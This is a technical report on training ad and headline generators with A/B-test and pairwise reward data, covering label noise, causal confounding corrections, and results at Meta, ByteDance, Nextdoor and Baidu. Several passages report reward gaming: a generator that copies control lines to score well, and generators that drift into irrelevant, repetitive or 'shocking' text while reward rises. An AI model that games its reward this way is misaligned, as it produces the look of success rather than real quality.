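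Results for AI judges conflict. *AIR* (2025), on how to build preference data, found that models aligned best when an AI annotator scored each response on its own. But *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (Katkuri, Kawada and Wachs, 2026) describes an earlier robotics system, RL-VLM-F, in which a vision-language model judged images of a robot's progress, and rewards learned from its pairwise choices beat its raw scores on every task tested. In the paper's own experiments, GPT-5.6 Luna ranked three, four or five images at once. In each of three environments, at least one of these group sizes did about as well as pairs or better, but picking the best of the three sizes after seeing the results favours rankings.

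*AIR* also shows that whether a judge scores or compares responses is a separate choice from the training method. Its annotator scored four responses per instruction, and the researchers turned the scores into preferred and rejected pairs for training.

### Position and distraction

When AI judges compare two outputs, the order can affect the verdict, a problem that doesn't arise when they see only one output at a time. Wang and colleagues cite a 2023 study that found a position bias of between 25% and 75% in the GPT-4 and Claude models of the time. Their human annotators preferred the second response in 41.6% of pairs and the first in 36.5%, but part of that gap may exist because stronger models wrote more of the second responses.

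Developers can show each pair in both orders and average the verdicts, as Jung and An did with headlines. *PrivacyAlign* (2026), which trains language-model agents to handle private information, does this for every pair in a group of responses, on a scale from −2 to +2. A response's reward is its average margin over the others. Eight responses require 56 judgements, compared with eight if the judge scores each response once. Averaging prevents either position from having an advantage, but if the judge reverses its verdict whenever the order changes, the average is close to a tie and provides little information about quality.

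Averaging a judge's results over both orders of showing the answers doesn't stop irrelevant features from swaying it. Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, tested this with four open Llama and Qwen models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. They recorded which of two answers each judge preferred, then had another model rewrite the losing answer to sound more assertive, long-winded or flattering, telling it to leave the facts and any errors unchanged. The judges saw each pair in both orders. The rewrite reversed the preference in about 35% of cases when the judges compared the answers, and in 9% when they scored each answer separately.

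A low reversal rate could just mean that the scores were too coarse to register small changes. On another set, where both answers followed every formatting instruction, the judges gave identical scores in 85% to 93% of cases. When comparing the same answers, they declared a tie in only 2% to 7% of cases, although the prompt allowed ties. Tripathi and colleagues therefore paired a correct answer with one that broke one to three instructions. Making the worse answer more assertive sharply reduced accuracy in comparisons, especially when it broke only one or two instructions, but barely affected accuracy in scoring. So the scores were sensitive enough to detect real faults, at least for formatting rules that a program can check.

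Comparing two answers cancels the content they share. This makes comparison useful, but it also means that whatever differs decides the verdict, even if it is only tone. Tone is a distraction when a judge is checking formatting rules, but it may be the reason people click on an ad, so these results don't carry over directly to judges of ad copy. The results also leave out the GPT models, whose position bias Tripathi and colleagues could not correct with their method, and they predate the strongest current judges.

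### The size of the gap and the quality of both

A single comparison shows which option won but not by how much. With many judges, Thurstone's formula converts the share of wins into a gap, but it measures that gap in units of the noise in the judges' own judgments. Text with a spelling mistake that everyone notices may lose 99% of comparisons, even if the mistake reduces sales only slightly. If all judges agree, the formula sets no upper limit on the gap.

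Asking for the strength of preference recovers some of this, and raised accuracy from 91.5% to 92.7% in the test by Wang and colleagues. Strength matters less for ranking whole systems. *Command A* (2025), a technical report on a business language model, describes evaluations in which annotators choose among five options, ranging from one answer being "much better" to the other being "much better". Counting strong and weak preferences equally did not change the ranking of models, although the finer scale made annotators more confident in their answers.

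A comparison also doesn't show whether the winner is good enough to use. Wang and colleagues gave annotators the option "Neither response is valid", but left those judgements out of the training data. Their regression model's scores typically fell between 0 and 4, with 4 for a perfectly helpful response, so a developer could discard everything below 3. Scores from their best Bradley-Terry model ran from −33.5 to 2.65 and had no such cut-off. In the *Command A* evaluations, annotators score each answer from 1 to 5 and can mark common faults before stating a preference. A later section covers training on both kinds of label.

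### Disagreement about criteria

Comparing is easier than scoring when people agree on the question but find it hard to put a number on the answer. For example, it is easier to see which of two circles is larger than to estimate what percentage of a box a circle fills. Comparing cut the error rate in that task from 17% to 6%.

The tagline task asked workers to judge originality, clarity and relevance together. Workers who compared taglines disagreed 44% of the time in the revised figures, as they would if they split about two to one on every pair. Judges can disagree even when each is certain. If tagline A is clearer, tagline B is more original, and half the judges care about clarity and half about originality, each tagline wins half the comparisons. A Bradley-Terry model then gives them equal scores, just as it would for two taglines that nobody could tell apart.

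Thurstone thought it safe to assume that opinions in a group were normally distributed only if the group was not "split in some curious way" over particular elements of a specimen. Judging clarity and originality separately, whether by ratings or comparisons, would expose such a split. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* converts ratings into a preference on each dimension of a hypothesis and trains its reward model to return one score per dimension.

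Cleaning the data can hide the split as well. In the raw preferences that Wang and colleagues collected, agreement was 0.489 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. They kept the three most similar judgements of each pair, then dropped the 10% of tasks where even those were far apart and the 22% of samples where the judgements averaged out to no preference. Agreement rose to 0.878. This removes careless answers, but it also removes pairs on which careful people want different things. Showing the same judges the same pair on another day would help separate carelessness from real disagreement, because careless judges would often change their answers, while judges with different criteria would repeat theirs.

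## How is a lift predictor trained from experiments?

In an A/B test, the label is what people did when they saw a headline, so judges don't have to agree on what makes one good. But many of the results are due to chance, and developers have to allow for that when they prepare the data.

### From a log of tests to training examples

A typical log has one row per version, with the text, the test it belonged to, and how many times it was shown and clicked. The first step is to keep only the tests in which the text alone varied. *Aligning Language Models with Observational Data* (Loghmani, 2025) started with the full Upworthy archive of 150,817 versions in 32,487 tests. Some tests changed the picture as well as the headline, and dropping them left 77,245 versions in 17,682 tests. Otherwise, a model that reads only headlines would have learned to attribute the effect of the pictures to the words.

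The next step is to check that the site split its traffic at random. If two versions are equally likely to be shown, a split at least as uneven as 2,100 to 1,900 happens by chance in about one test in 600. Uneven counts were part of the evidence for Upworthy's caching fault. Aubin Le Quere and Ebersole estimate in *Correction to the Upworthy Research Archive* that the fault may have affected 7,004 tests, or 22% of the total. According to the Upworthy Research Archive (2024), the imbalance also varied with the hour of publication, which random assignment would not produce. The data now include a column that flags the suspect tests.

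Developers can turn the remaining versions into training examples by computing each variant's lift over its control or, if a test has no control, by forming every pair of versions. A test with k versions gives k(k − 1)/2 pairs, so ten versions give 45 pairs and two give one, but ten measurements contain only nine independent differences. Weighting each pair by 1/k makes a test's total weight proportional to its number of independent differences, k − 1.

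Some developers keep one pair per test. For example, *AgenticGen* (2026), a paper on advertising videos, pairs the best performer in a group with the worst. Luck as well as quality determines which performers come out best and worst. If five texts all have a true click rate of 3% and each is shown 2,000 times, the highest measured rate will exceed the lowest by 0.9 percentage points on average.

### How often the label is wrong

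Suppose two texts have true click rates of 3.0% and 3.2%, and each gets 2,000 showings. The difference between their measured rates has a standard error of

√(0.030 × 0.970 / 2,000 + 0.032 × 0.968 / 2,000) = 0.55 points,

nearly three times the true difference. The better text therefore records the higher rate only about 64% of the time, counting a tie as half. Even a model that always picks the better text would have a measured accuracy of 64% on such pairs.

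Label noise also makes models look more alike than they are. The last column below assumes that the model's mistakes are unrelated to random noise in the test results.

| Showings per version | Measured accuracy of a perfect model | Measured accuracy of a model that is right 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 64% | 59% |
| 10,000 | 79% | 68% |
| 50,000 | 97% | 78% |

Detecting this difference in a single test by the usual standard (5% significance and an 80% chance of success) would take about 118,000 showings per version, more than 30 times Upworthy's average. According to *LOLA*, the site never calculated in advance how much traffic a test needed. A reward model can learn from thousands of much smaller tests, so the minimum sample only has to exclude versions with too few clicks or sales to give a meaningful rate. For example, with 200 visitors per version and a true conversion rate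 of 1%, 13% of versions would record no sales.

A stricter option is to keep only pairs with a statistically significant difference. Loghmani did this at the 5% level, which left 41,624 pairs. If every pair were like the one above, about 6.5% would pass, and 15% of those would have the wrong winner. The measured gap in each passing pair would be at least 1.07 points, more than five times the true gap, so a model trained on the sizes of these gaps would greatly overestimate lift.

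The filter makes the labels more accurate but discards evidence. Out of 1,000 such pairs, the better text wins about 642 and loses 358. After filtering, it wins about 55 and loses 10. The unfiltered result is stronger evidence that the text is better, even though a smaller share of its labels are correct.

Percentage lift has a further problem, because the control's error is in the denominator. A control that converts 1% of 2,000 visitors makes 20 sales on average, with a standard error of 4.4 sales, or 22% of that average. If the control happens to make only 16 sales, a variant that converts exactly 1% appears to have a lift of +25%. If the control makes 24, the same variant appears to have a lift of −17%. Variants identical to their control would show an average lift of about +5% instead of zero, because these errors don't cancel out. All the variants in a test also share the control's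 error, so testing more of them against the same control doesn't reduce it.

### Choosing a loss and weights

In the table, d is the model's score for version 1 minus its score for version 2, and y₁ and y₂ are the measured rates. For the two Bradley-Terry losses, version 1 is the recorded winner.

| Loss | Formula for one pair | What the model learns |
|---|---|---|
| Squared difference | (d − (y₁ − y₂))² | lift in percentage points |
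| Squared log ratio | (d − ln(y₁/y₂))² | log ratio of the rates |
| Bradley-Terry | −log σ(d) | how reliably version 1 wins |
| Bradley-Terry with a margin | −log σ(d − m) | the winner, with a wider gap for a larger m |

The squared losses use the size of each measured lift, including the part due to chance. The log ratio is symmetric, so it avoids most of the upward bias in percentage lift, but it is undefined if a version gets no clicks. A common fix is to add half a click to every count.

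The Bradley-Terry loss is less sensitive to extreme results, but its scores depend on how large the tests were. For the texts with click rates of 3.0% and 3.2%, the best-fitting score gap is 0.59 if every test has 2,000 showings per version and 1.34 if every test has 10,000. Adding a margin m that grows with the measured lift restores some information about the lift's size. If the scores differ by 1, the loss is 0.31 without a margin and 0.69 with a margin of 1, so training pushes the scores further apart. However, a large measured lift may be due to luck, and the margin then pushes the scores further apart than the true difference between the texts justifies.

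Pairs from larger tests should get more weight. The standard weight is 1/v, where v is the noise variance of the measured difference, so a test with 20,000 showings per version gets ten times the weight of one with 2,000. This is too much if the model also misses real differences between texts, because extra showings don't reduce that error. If the missed differences have variance u, the better weight is 1/(v + u). With the variances from the earlier example (v = 0.29 at 2,000 showings and u = 0.08 for a model whose predictions don't depend on wording), the larger test gets only 3.4 times the weight.

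Jung and An avoid several of these problems by fitting the click counts directly. A given score gap then means the same thing at every test size, versions with no clicks cause no trouble, and versions shown more often automatically get more weight.

### Holding out whole tests

All versions from one experiment should go on the same side of the split between training and test data. If an experiment compared headlines A, B and C, the pair A–B could end up in the training data and A–C in the test data. The model would then have already seen A win or lose, and both pairs would contain the same measurement of A. If chance inflated that measurement, a model that memorised it would get credit for predicting the inflated result.

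Jung and An split the tests by date, training on those created before October 2014 and evaluating on later ones. This also matches how a company would use the model. They held out the last three months of the training period for tuning and used the final test data only once per model. Besides accuracy on tests with a clear winner, they measured how much better each model predicts clicks than assuming that all headlines in a test share one click rate. This second measure can use tests without a clear winner.

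Even a clean train-test split doesn't measure how well the predictor works on texts that a generator will write later. *Let AI Entertain You* used accuracy on past pairs to compare reward models, but ran new A/B tests for the final evaluation.

### Estimating levels first or the effect directly

A test measures the average lift across its audience, but not the lift for a single visitor, because each visitor sees only one version. If the click rate is 3.0% for the control and 3.2% for the variant, the variant could have won over 0.2% of visitors and lost none. The same rates would result if it won over 3.2% and lost a different 3.0%, everyone who would have clicked on the control.

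What developers can estimate is the average lift among visitors, or contexts, with the same recorded features x:

τ(x) = E[Y(1) − Y(0) | x],

where Y(1) is the outcome under the variant and Y(0) the outcome under the control. Künzel, Sekhon and colleagues (2017), in *Meta-learners for Estimating Heterogeneous Treatment Effects using Machine Learning*, show that the best estimate of this average, by squared error, is also the best available guess for each individual. They compare ways of building the estimate from ordinary regression models.

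The S-learner (S for "single") fits one model to all outcomes, with the version shown as an input, and subtracts its predictions for the two versions. *Meta-Learners for Estimation of Causal Effects* (2022) traces the idea partly to marketing research on uplift, the change in a customer's behaviour that a campaign causes. Subtracting a pointwise reward model's scores for two texts works the same way. An S-learner can give little or no weight to the version if other inputs predict the outcome much better, which shrinks the estimated lift towards zero.

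The T-learner (T for "two") fits one model to the control group and another to the variant group, then subtracts the control prediction from the variant prediction. This can be unstable, as Xinkun Nie and Stefan Wager explain in *Quasi-Oracle Estimation of Heterogeneous Treatment Effects*, the paper that introduced the R-learner. Regression methods such as the lasso shrink coefficients towards zero to avoid overfitting. Two separate models can shrink by different amounts, especially if one group is much larger, and the subtraction then produces a lift where none exists.

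Künzel and colleagues propose the X-learner for groups of unequal size. It uses the control data to predict what each person in the variant group would have done under the control, subtracts that prediction from what the person did, and fits a model to the differences. It does the same in reverse for the control group, then averages the two models' estimates of lift, with more weight on the estimate that relies on predictions from the larger group's data.

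The X-learner's advantage over the T-learner is greatest when lift follows a simpler pattern than the outcomes do. If the outcomes are an irregular function of one feature but lift is a linear function of it, the T-learner's squared error shrinks like n^(−2/3) and the X-learner's like 1/n, where n is the size of the variant group. With 1,000 people in that group, and ignoring constants, the error is 0.01 for the T-learner and 0.001 for the X-learner, but the X-learner needs a control group of about 32,000 to achieve its faster rate.

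The R-learner, which subtracts the expected outcome first, minimises the average of

((Y − m(x)) − (W − e(x)) τ(x))²,

where W is 1 for the variant and 0 for the control, e(x) is the chance of getting the variant, and m(x) is the expected outcome when the version is unknown. In an even split, e(x) is ½, so the model expects half the lift above m(x) from people who saw the variant and half the lift below it from the rest. The predictions m and e for each person must come from models trained on other people, or overfitting would remove part of the effect.

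Künzel and colleagues compared the first three methods on a voting experiment in Michigan, in which 38,218 people got a letter promising to tell their neighbours whether they voted and 191,243 got no letter. The letter raised turnout by 8.1 percentage points. With all the data, the three methods gave similar estimates. In simulations of smaller samples from this experiment, the X-learner had the lowest error and the T-learner the highest. In other simulations, the S-learner did best when most effects were zero, and the T-learner did best when the two groups' outcomes followed unrelated patterns.

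Nie and Wager took a study that had found no effect from phone calls to voters and added an artificial effect, so they knew the true effect. With flexible tree-based models for m and e and a lasso for the effect, the R-learner had a mean squared error of 0.00047. Using trees for the effect as well raised the error to 0.00123, and BART, a popular tree-based alternative, had an error of 0.00405. Subtle effects may need a simpler model than outcomes do, though this evidence comes from one data set with an effect that the researchers chose.

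In both studies, everyone in the treated group got the same kind of letter or call. A lift predictor has to learn from thousands of texts, most of them tested only once, so it can't fit a separate model for each text as the T-learner would. Value difference regression subtracts the average result of each test, which is closer to the R-learner but has the advantage that the average is measured instead of predicted.

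### What goes wrong without random assignment

Most companies have far more records of texts that ran alone than of experiments. The records of texts that ran alone may be confounded, meaning that something else influenced both which text people saw and how they responded.

Uneven delivery can create an apparent lift between identical texts. Suppose both get clicks on 2% of showings in the morning and 4% in the evening. Text A gets 1,500 morning and 500 evening showings, and text B gets the reverse. A's overall rate is 2.5% and B's is 3.5%, so B appears to have a 40% lift over A. Pairing the two texts doesn't remove this error, because they were shown in different proportions in the morning and evening.

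Time trends have the same effect. Loghmani used posts from Academia Stack Exchange, a question-and-answer forum where answers posted on Mondays get higher scores than those posted on Fridays. Question scores and page views follow the same weekly pattern, so traffic is a more likely cause than better writing. Loghmani added "Happy Monday!" to the start of every Monday answer and paired answers to the same question by score. Loghmani then used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a generator on such pairs without a separate reward model. *CTR-Driven Ad Text Generation via Online Feedback Preference Optimization* (2025) uses a method based on DPO for ads.

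The share of generated answers containing "Happy" rose from 13.7% before DPO, close to the one in seven expected from the data, to 21.2% afterwards. But the training pairs only slightly favored Monday answers. When only one answer in a pair came from a Monday, it won 958 times and lost 887 times, and a split at least that uneven would happen by chance about one time in ten. Repeating the experiment with a phrase added to Friday answers would show whether DPO learned the Monday advantage or amplifies any common opening.

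Readers also choose what they read. *Optimizing Language Models for Human Preferences is a Causal Inference Problem* (Lin, Ben-Michael and Morency, 2024) gives the example of people who use hate speech, who are more likely both to read hateful posts and to rate them highly. The average rating of such posts therefore overstates how favorably the general public would respond.

Unrandomised records can also be useful. Loghmani simulated them by keeping one random headline from each Upworthy test and training a model to predict its click rate. On headline pairs from other tests, the model scored 0.74 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A model trained on pairs from experiments scored 0.82. The first model was trained on about 26% as many headlines and with a different loss, so the comparison doesn't isolate the value of randomised pairs.

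The model trained on single headlines predicted held-out click rates best with a penalty of 18,000 on large weights, but it ranked headlines within tests best with a penalty of 50,000. At the higher penalty, its predictions followed monthly changes in click rates less closely. A company that trains on historical click rates can therefore benefit from even a few experiments, if only to choose settings like this penalty.

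### Two ways to correct for confounding

Lin and colleagues' method, causal preference optimisation (CPO), starts with texts randomly assigned to readers in an experiment and reweights the outcomes to match what a new generator would write. If the generator would write a text three times as often as it appeared in the experiment, that text's outcome counts three times. The average weighted outcome estimates how well the generator would do, and training adjusts the generator to raise that average.

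A few large weights can make the estimate very noisy. The doubly robust version, DR-CPO, therefore adds a pointwise reward model g:

value = average of weight × (outcome − g) in the experiment + average of g over the generator's texts.

If g overrates question headlines by one point, their outcomes in the experiment average one point below g's predictions, and the first term cancels the error. The estimate is unbiased if either the weights or g is correct, so developers can train g on a large confounded data set as long as they also have a randomised one.

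Lin and colleagues tested CPO and DR-CPO with a Llama 2 model, using GPT-4 to judge which of two generated texts was better. On texts about the 2019–2020 Hong Kong protests, where readers had rated their support for US involvement from 0 to 100, CPO beat both DR-CPO and a generator trained on a reward model alone. On social media comments, where the goal was less hateful text, DR-CPO beat the reward-model-only generator.

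Lin and colleagues then reversed the sign of every outcome in the reward model's Hong Kong training data. The generator that relied on the reward model alone got significantly worse, but DR-CPO improved. They don't explain the improvement. The reward model may have contributed little but noise before the reversal, which would also explain why CPO did better without it.

The evidence has two weaknesses. GPT-4 agreed with human judges only slightly more than chance (0.22, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect), although the humans agreed with each other no better (0.17). Lin and colleagues estimated the weights with a language model because this worked better in practice, so the guarantee, which assumes known weights, doesn't strictly cover their experiments.

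Loghmani's correction, DeconfoundLM, doesn't require a randomised data set, but the developer must have recorded the confounder. It assumes that

outcome = effect of the text + effect of the confounder + noise,

estimates the confounder's effect, subtracts it from every outcome, and trains the reward model on the remainder. The estimate comes from an instrumental variable, something that shifts the confounder but influences the outcome in no other way.

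Loghmani tested it on sports headlines with artificial outcomes. A headline's outcome was its positive sentiment plus a tenth of the team's popularity, plus noise. In one scenario, popularity was unrelated to sentiment. In the other, popularity fell by 10.5 for each unit of sentiment, so the outcome changed by 1 − 1.05 = −0.05 per unit on average, and more positive headlines appeared to do slightly worse. The table gives the average sentiment of headlines after reinforcement learning, compared with 0.476 before.

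| What the reward model learned from | Popularity unrelated to sentiment | Popularity falls with sentiment |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment plus noise, no confounding | 0.881 | 0.881 |
| Observed outcome | 0.727 | 0.493 |
| Observed outcome, with popularity in the prompt | 0.802 | 0.494 |
| Observed outcome, with popularity as a numerical input | 0.822 | 0.521 |
| Outcome after DeconfoundLM's correction | 0.842 | 0.850 |

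When popularity was unrelated to sentiment, training with the uncorrected reward model still made the generator's headlines more positive, but it also nearly doubled mentions of the popular East Coast teams, from 613 to 1,190 in 3,000 headlines. With the correction, there were 531 mentions. Adding the confounder as an input to the reward model helped in the first scenario but hardly at all in the second.

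These results are a best case for DeconfoundLM, because Loghmani generated the outcomes with the same additive formula that the method assumes. With real records, developers must also decide what counts as a confounder. Upworthy's click rates changed from month to month, and Loghmani notes that this may partly reflect changes in the editorial team. If so, subtracting the effect of the month would also remove some of the effect of better headlines.

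## What happened when companies trained generators on relative performance?

Meta, ByteDance and Nextdoor each report gains in live tests of generators that they trained or filtered with relative performance data. Meta's ad-writing model raised click-through rates by 6.7%, and ByteDance's video generator raised them by 2.7% on TikTok. Nextdoor, a social network for neighbourhoods, used a reward model to choose its email subject lines and got 1% more visits. These gains don't show that relative rewards work better than absolute ones, because each test compared the system with an alternative built without a reward model. Baidu, the Chinese search company, also reports a gain with a reward model that predicts an absolute rate.

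### Where the training comparisons came from

Advertisers on Facebook can type the text of an ad, have a language model suggest variations, and run up to five versions. Jiang and colleagues set out to train a better model for this, AdLlama, using records from an older feature in which advertisers wrote every version themselves. They kept English texts of 100 to 1,000 characters that had each been shown at least 2,000 times, and formed about 7 million pairs of ads that differed only in body text.

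They attribute the difference in click rate between the two versions in a pair to the text. This assumes that both versions reached similar people, but the older feature looked for the most engaging version while the ad was running, so the two may have reached different audiences.

*AgenticGen* reports that ByteDance reserved some of TikTok's traffic for comparing generated video ads. The company attached 12 videos to each product and, to make the comparisons fair, showed them to viewers at random, bypassing the stages that normally select and rank ads. It used a video for training only if it had at least 1,000 showings. For each product, the videos with the highest and lowest click rates formed a pair, and one month of logs yielded a million pairs. Luck still affects which videos get the highest and lowest rates.

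ByteDance also took its pairs from the generator it wanted to improve, so its reward model learned from the kind of video it would later score. Meta's reward model, by contrast, learned from human writing but then scored machine-generated text.

Nextdoor's 2023 data came from emails that each promoted one post. The control subject line was the first few words of the post, and ChatGPT wrote the alternative. In one example from *Let AI Entertain You*, the control was "There is a petition in Papillion to try and get". ChatGPT's "Support backyard chickens in Papillion, NE!" was more informative, but its click rate was 56% of the control's.

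For each post, Nextdoor divided ChatGPT's click rate by the control's. A ratio above 1.10 counted as a win for ChatGPT, and one below 0.90 as a win for the control. Nextdoor dropped posts with ratios in between and posts with fewer than 300 sends. At a click rate of 5%, 300 emails yield only about 15 clicks, so a 10% difference could easily be luck.

*Causal Alignment* (2024), by Panagiotis Angelopoulos, Kevin Lee and Sanjog Misra, is also about email marketing. Loghmani cites it as an example of fine-tuning a language model on A/B tests, and Jiang and colleagues list it among studies that measured benefits from generative AI.

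### How well the reward models picked winners

| Company | Choice the reward model had to make | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | which of two ad texts had the higher click rate | about 57% |
| ByteDance | which of two videos was the best of its group and which the worst | 60.85% |
| Nextdoor | whether ChatGPT's line or the post's own words won by at least 10% | 66.85% |

These figures aren't directly comparable, because some pairs are easier than others. One way to put them on a common scale is to convert them into correlations. If differences in predicted score and in measured click rate are jointly normal with a correlation of r, then

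accuracy = 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π.

Meta's 57% corresponds to a correlation of about 0.22, so the reward model's scores explain about 5% of the variance in measured differences.

Measurement noise explains part of the shortfall. With the text effects and noise from the earlier example (0.2 and 0.38 points), even a perfect model of the wording would pick the recorded winner only 65% of the time, and a model with 57% accuracy would have a correlation of 0.47 with the true click rates. Many of Meta's ads probably had more than 2,000 showings, so their labels would be less noisy and the model itself would account for more of the shortfall.

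A weak predictor can still be useful when it chooses among several texts. If it picks the highest-scoring of five, the expected gain in click rate is

gain = r × 1.16 × standard deviation of the measured rates,

where 1.16 is the average height of the largest of five draws from a standard normal distribution. With the numbers from the example, the gain is 0.11 points, or 3.6% of a 3% click rate. This assumes that the reward model is as accurate on the generator's texts as on the advertisers' own.

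ByteDance's pairs were easier to rank because each consisted of the best and worst of 12 videos, which are on average 3.26 standard deviations apart. Under the same normal assumption, 60.85% accuracy on such pairs corresponds to a correlation of only 0.12, or about 54% accuracy on two videos picked at random from a group. Meta's 57% is the better result unless Meta also selected pairs with large gaps, although ByteDance's labels may have been noisier. The ByteDance team attributes the moderate accuracy partly to missing information about viewers, such as their viewing history.

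Nextdoor's reward model had the highest accuracy, 66.85%, but that is about eight points better than always choosing the post's own words, which would have been right 59% of the time. ChatGPT's line won in only about 40% of the training examples, and the precision and recall that the developers report imply a similar share, 41%, in the test data. GPT-3.5 without training on Nextdoor's data scored 42.5%, close to the 41% it would have got by always choosing ChatGPT's line.

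### The offline tests of pointwise and pairwise training

All three companies also tried a pointwise reward model. Meta's was worse at ranking similar texts, but Jiang and colleagues give no figures. ByteDance's reached 52.92% on 10,000 validation pairs, almost eight points below its pairwise model. The sampling error of each figure is about half a point, so chance can't explain the gap.

But ByteDance's pointwise model was a classifier that labelled each video as positive or negative, not a model that predicted click rates. If those labels came from the same best and worst videos, every product supplied one of each, so the labels did not reflect the product's popularity. The classifier still needed one threshold between good and bad for all products, whereas the pairwise loss lets each product have its own. This could explain the gap, but the result doesn't show how well a regression on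 click rates would have done, especially one given each product's usual rate.

At Nextdoor, the pointwise model outperformed the pairwise one. The pointwise model classified a single subject line as engaging or not, while the pairwise model compared two lines and selected the winner. The developers trained both on the same data for one to four passes. The pairwise model peaked at 64.98% on the second pass, while the pointwise model was still improving on the fourth, when it reached 66.85%. Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2024) confirm in *Large Language Models for Social Networks* that Nextdoor used the pointwise model in its live emails.

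This conflicts with ByteDance's result less than it seems to, partly because the two companies' pairwise models have different designs. ByteDance's model gives each video its own score and compares the scores only during training. Nextdoor's pointwise model also predicted lift in the sense used here, because its yes-or-no labels recorded which line had won on the same post. Neither comparison included a model trained on the click rates themselves.

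### What the generators learned

Nextdoor changed its generator least. For each post, the reward model scored ChatGPT's line and a control line taken from the post's own words, and users saw the one that scored higher. The developers also fine-tuned a small GPT-3 model to write winning lines, but they kept ChatGPT. The reward model scored the GPT-3 model's lines at least as high as the control in 84% of cases, but 72% of those lines were exact copies of the control. Because the control had won most of the training comparisons, copying it was an easy way to score well.

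The developers also let ChatGPT write up to five lines per post. Picking the best of five raised the average reward score by 42% over a single line, but a live test showed no clear gain over choosing between ChatGPT's line and the control. The developers suspect that a difference in how they stored the lines added noise to that test.

Meta used reinforcement learning, with the objective

reward model's score − β × distance from the starting model − α × length of the text.

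The distance term keeps the new model's writing close to the old model's. Jiang and colleagues added the length penalty because the model tended to write texts that were too long. Even with both penalties, the texts became irrelevant or repetitive after a certain number of training steps, while the score kept rising. They attribute this to overoptimisation. They chose which version of the model to release using a second reward model, trained on different data, and a small number of human judgements.

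*From What Works to Why It Works* reports a more extreme case. After its authors fine-tuned a generator on A/B tests, the share of headlines containing the word "shocking" rose from 0.7% to 43.7%, and the vocabulary narrowed.

ByteDance tried to prevent such problems with a second reward model for quality. Advertising experts wrote a rubric covering the script, visual content, decoration and sound of a video. Three annotators judged each pair of videos, and the developers kept only the 10,000 pairs on which all three agreed. The model agreed with the annotators on 69.5% of held-out pairs, but it picked the video with more clicks only 53.3% of the time. Viewers' clicks evidently depended mainly on things other than the experts' idea of quality.

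The generator was then trained in two stages. It first learned from past winners and losers with DPO, the method that trains directly on pairs. The second stage used group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), in which the generator produces eight outputs for the same product and training favours those that score above the group's average. The table compares each version's videos with those the generator made before either stage. Both win rates come from ByteDance's reward models.

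| Training | Win rate on predicted clicks | Win rate on the quality rubric |
|---|---|---|
| DPO only | 54.18% | 49.48% |
| DPO, then GRPO with the performance reward | 61.04% | 51.74% |
| DPO, then GRPO with the rubric reward | 50.78% | 60.24% |
| DPO, then GRPO with a 60:40 mixture | 60.52% | 55.86% |

Training on one reward did little to improve scores on the other. Training on the mixture kept almost all of the improvement in predicted clicks and scored four points higher on the rubric than training on the performance reward alone. However, the same models supplied the rewards and graded the results, so the high win rates show that the generator learned to score well with those models. That is weaker evidence than viewers' behaviour, and ByteDance reports no live test of the separate rewards.

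ByteDance's reward also isn't purely relative. Before the system writes a video's script and editing instructions, it chooses strategies, such as re-cutting existing footage or adding a stronger call to action. Half of the reward for that choice depends on how closely it matches the winning choice for the same product. The other half depends on each strategy's average click rate across all products. If the system mostly uses a strategy for popular products, the strategy gets credit for their popularity, which is the error that comparisons within a product are meant to remove.

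### How the generators did with real audiences

In a ten-week live test from February to April 2024, Meta gave AdLlama to 17,217 US advertisers and an older model to another 17,632. The older model had learned to imitate ads rewritten by a larger language model or by contractors, without any data on clicks.

Advertisers with AdLlama had a click-through rate of 3.44%, 13% higher than the 3.04% for the others. After adjusting for the advertisers' earlier click rates, industry, budget and other characteristics, Jiang and colleagues estimate a gain of 6.7% (p = 0.0296). Their standard error implies a 95% confidence interval from about 0.7% to 13%, so AdLlama probably helped, but the size of the benefit is very uncertain.

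Better wording may not account for the whole 6.7% increase in click rate. Advertisers with AdLlama created an average of 19.9 text variations, compared with 16.8 in the other group, but about the same number of ads. Meta's delivery system shows the best-performing variations more often, so a larger choice could raise the click rate even if the average text were no better. The click rate also covers all new ads of the relevant type that advertisers made during the test, including those without AI-written text. The 6.7% is therefore the effect of giving advertisers a better tool, and the effect of replacing one AI-written text with another could be larger or smaller.

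ByteDance's test compared the system before and after DPO and GRPO. Click-through rate rose by 2.72% and conversions per click by 2.63%. Advertiser value, which counts each conversion at the price the advertiser bid for it, rose by 9.61%.

The first two gains multiply to 5.4% more conversions per showing. The other 4% or so of the rise in advertiser value must come from larger gains where bids are higher. The ByteDance team suggests that higher bidders supply better source material for the videos. The increase in conversions is encouraging because the reward model learned from clicks, which are only a proxy for sales.

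*AgenticGen* reports no confidence intervals or sample sizes for these gains. The test also ran in the reserved traffic, where generated videos don't compete with advertisers' own. ByteDance had earlier made gains of about the same size without a reward model. When it replaced a largely manual process with the first version of the system, click-through rate rose by 3.48%, conversions per click by 2.30% and advertiser value by 9.83%.

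At Nextdoor, the reward model turned a loss in sessions, or visits to the site, into a small gain. The table shows the change in sessions compared with using the post's own words.

| Subject line | Change in sessions |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT writes a new line | −6.5% |
| ChatGPT extracts a line from the post | −2.8% |
| Reward model chooses between ChatGPT's extracted line and the post's own words | +1% |

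Weekly active users rose by 0.4% and advertising revenue by 1%. The reported precision and recall imply that the reward model selected ChatGPT's line for only about 23% of the test posts. If the live posts were similar, most of the benefit of adding the reward model came from rejecting ChatGPT's lines.

Zeng and colleagues also tried ChatGPT on push notifications, without a reward model. Notifications that summarised a post, in any of three ways, got 6% to 14% fewer opens than those using the post's own words. The test used an off-the-shelf 2023 model with a short prompt, so it is weak evidence of how current models would perform without a reward model.

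### Did relative rewards cause the gains?

*RELATE* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Baidu that writes search ads. Its main performance reward is absolute. A model predicts the share of showings that lead to a click and then a conversion, using only the search query, information about the ad and the new text.

The comparison comes in later, during GRPO. The generator writes five texts for the same query, and each text's total reward r, which also includes terms for relevance and correctness, becomes

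(r − mean reward of the five) / standard deviation of the five.

This subtraction removes the advantage an ad gets from a query that has a high conversion rate whatever the ad says. But it can't correct the reward model's mistakes about wording. A model that had wrongly learned that question headlines raise clicks, as in the earlier example of celebrity stories, would still score questions above the other texts in the same group.

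Results from Wang and colleagues at Baidu also show that an absolute reward can damage text in much the same way as a relative one. The table gives average rewards after 150 training steps, as they added one type of reward at a time. Higher is better in every column.

| Rewards used in training | Predicted conversion rate | Diversity | Semantic quality |
|---|---|---|---|
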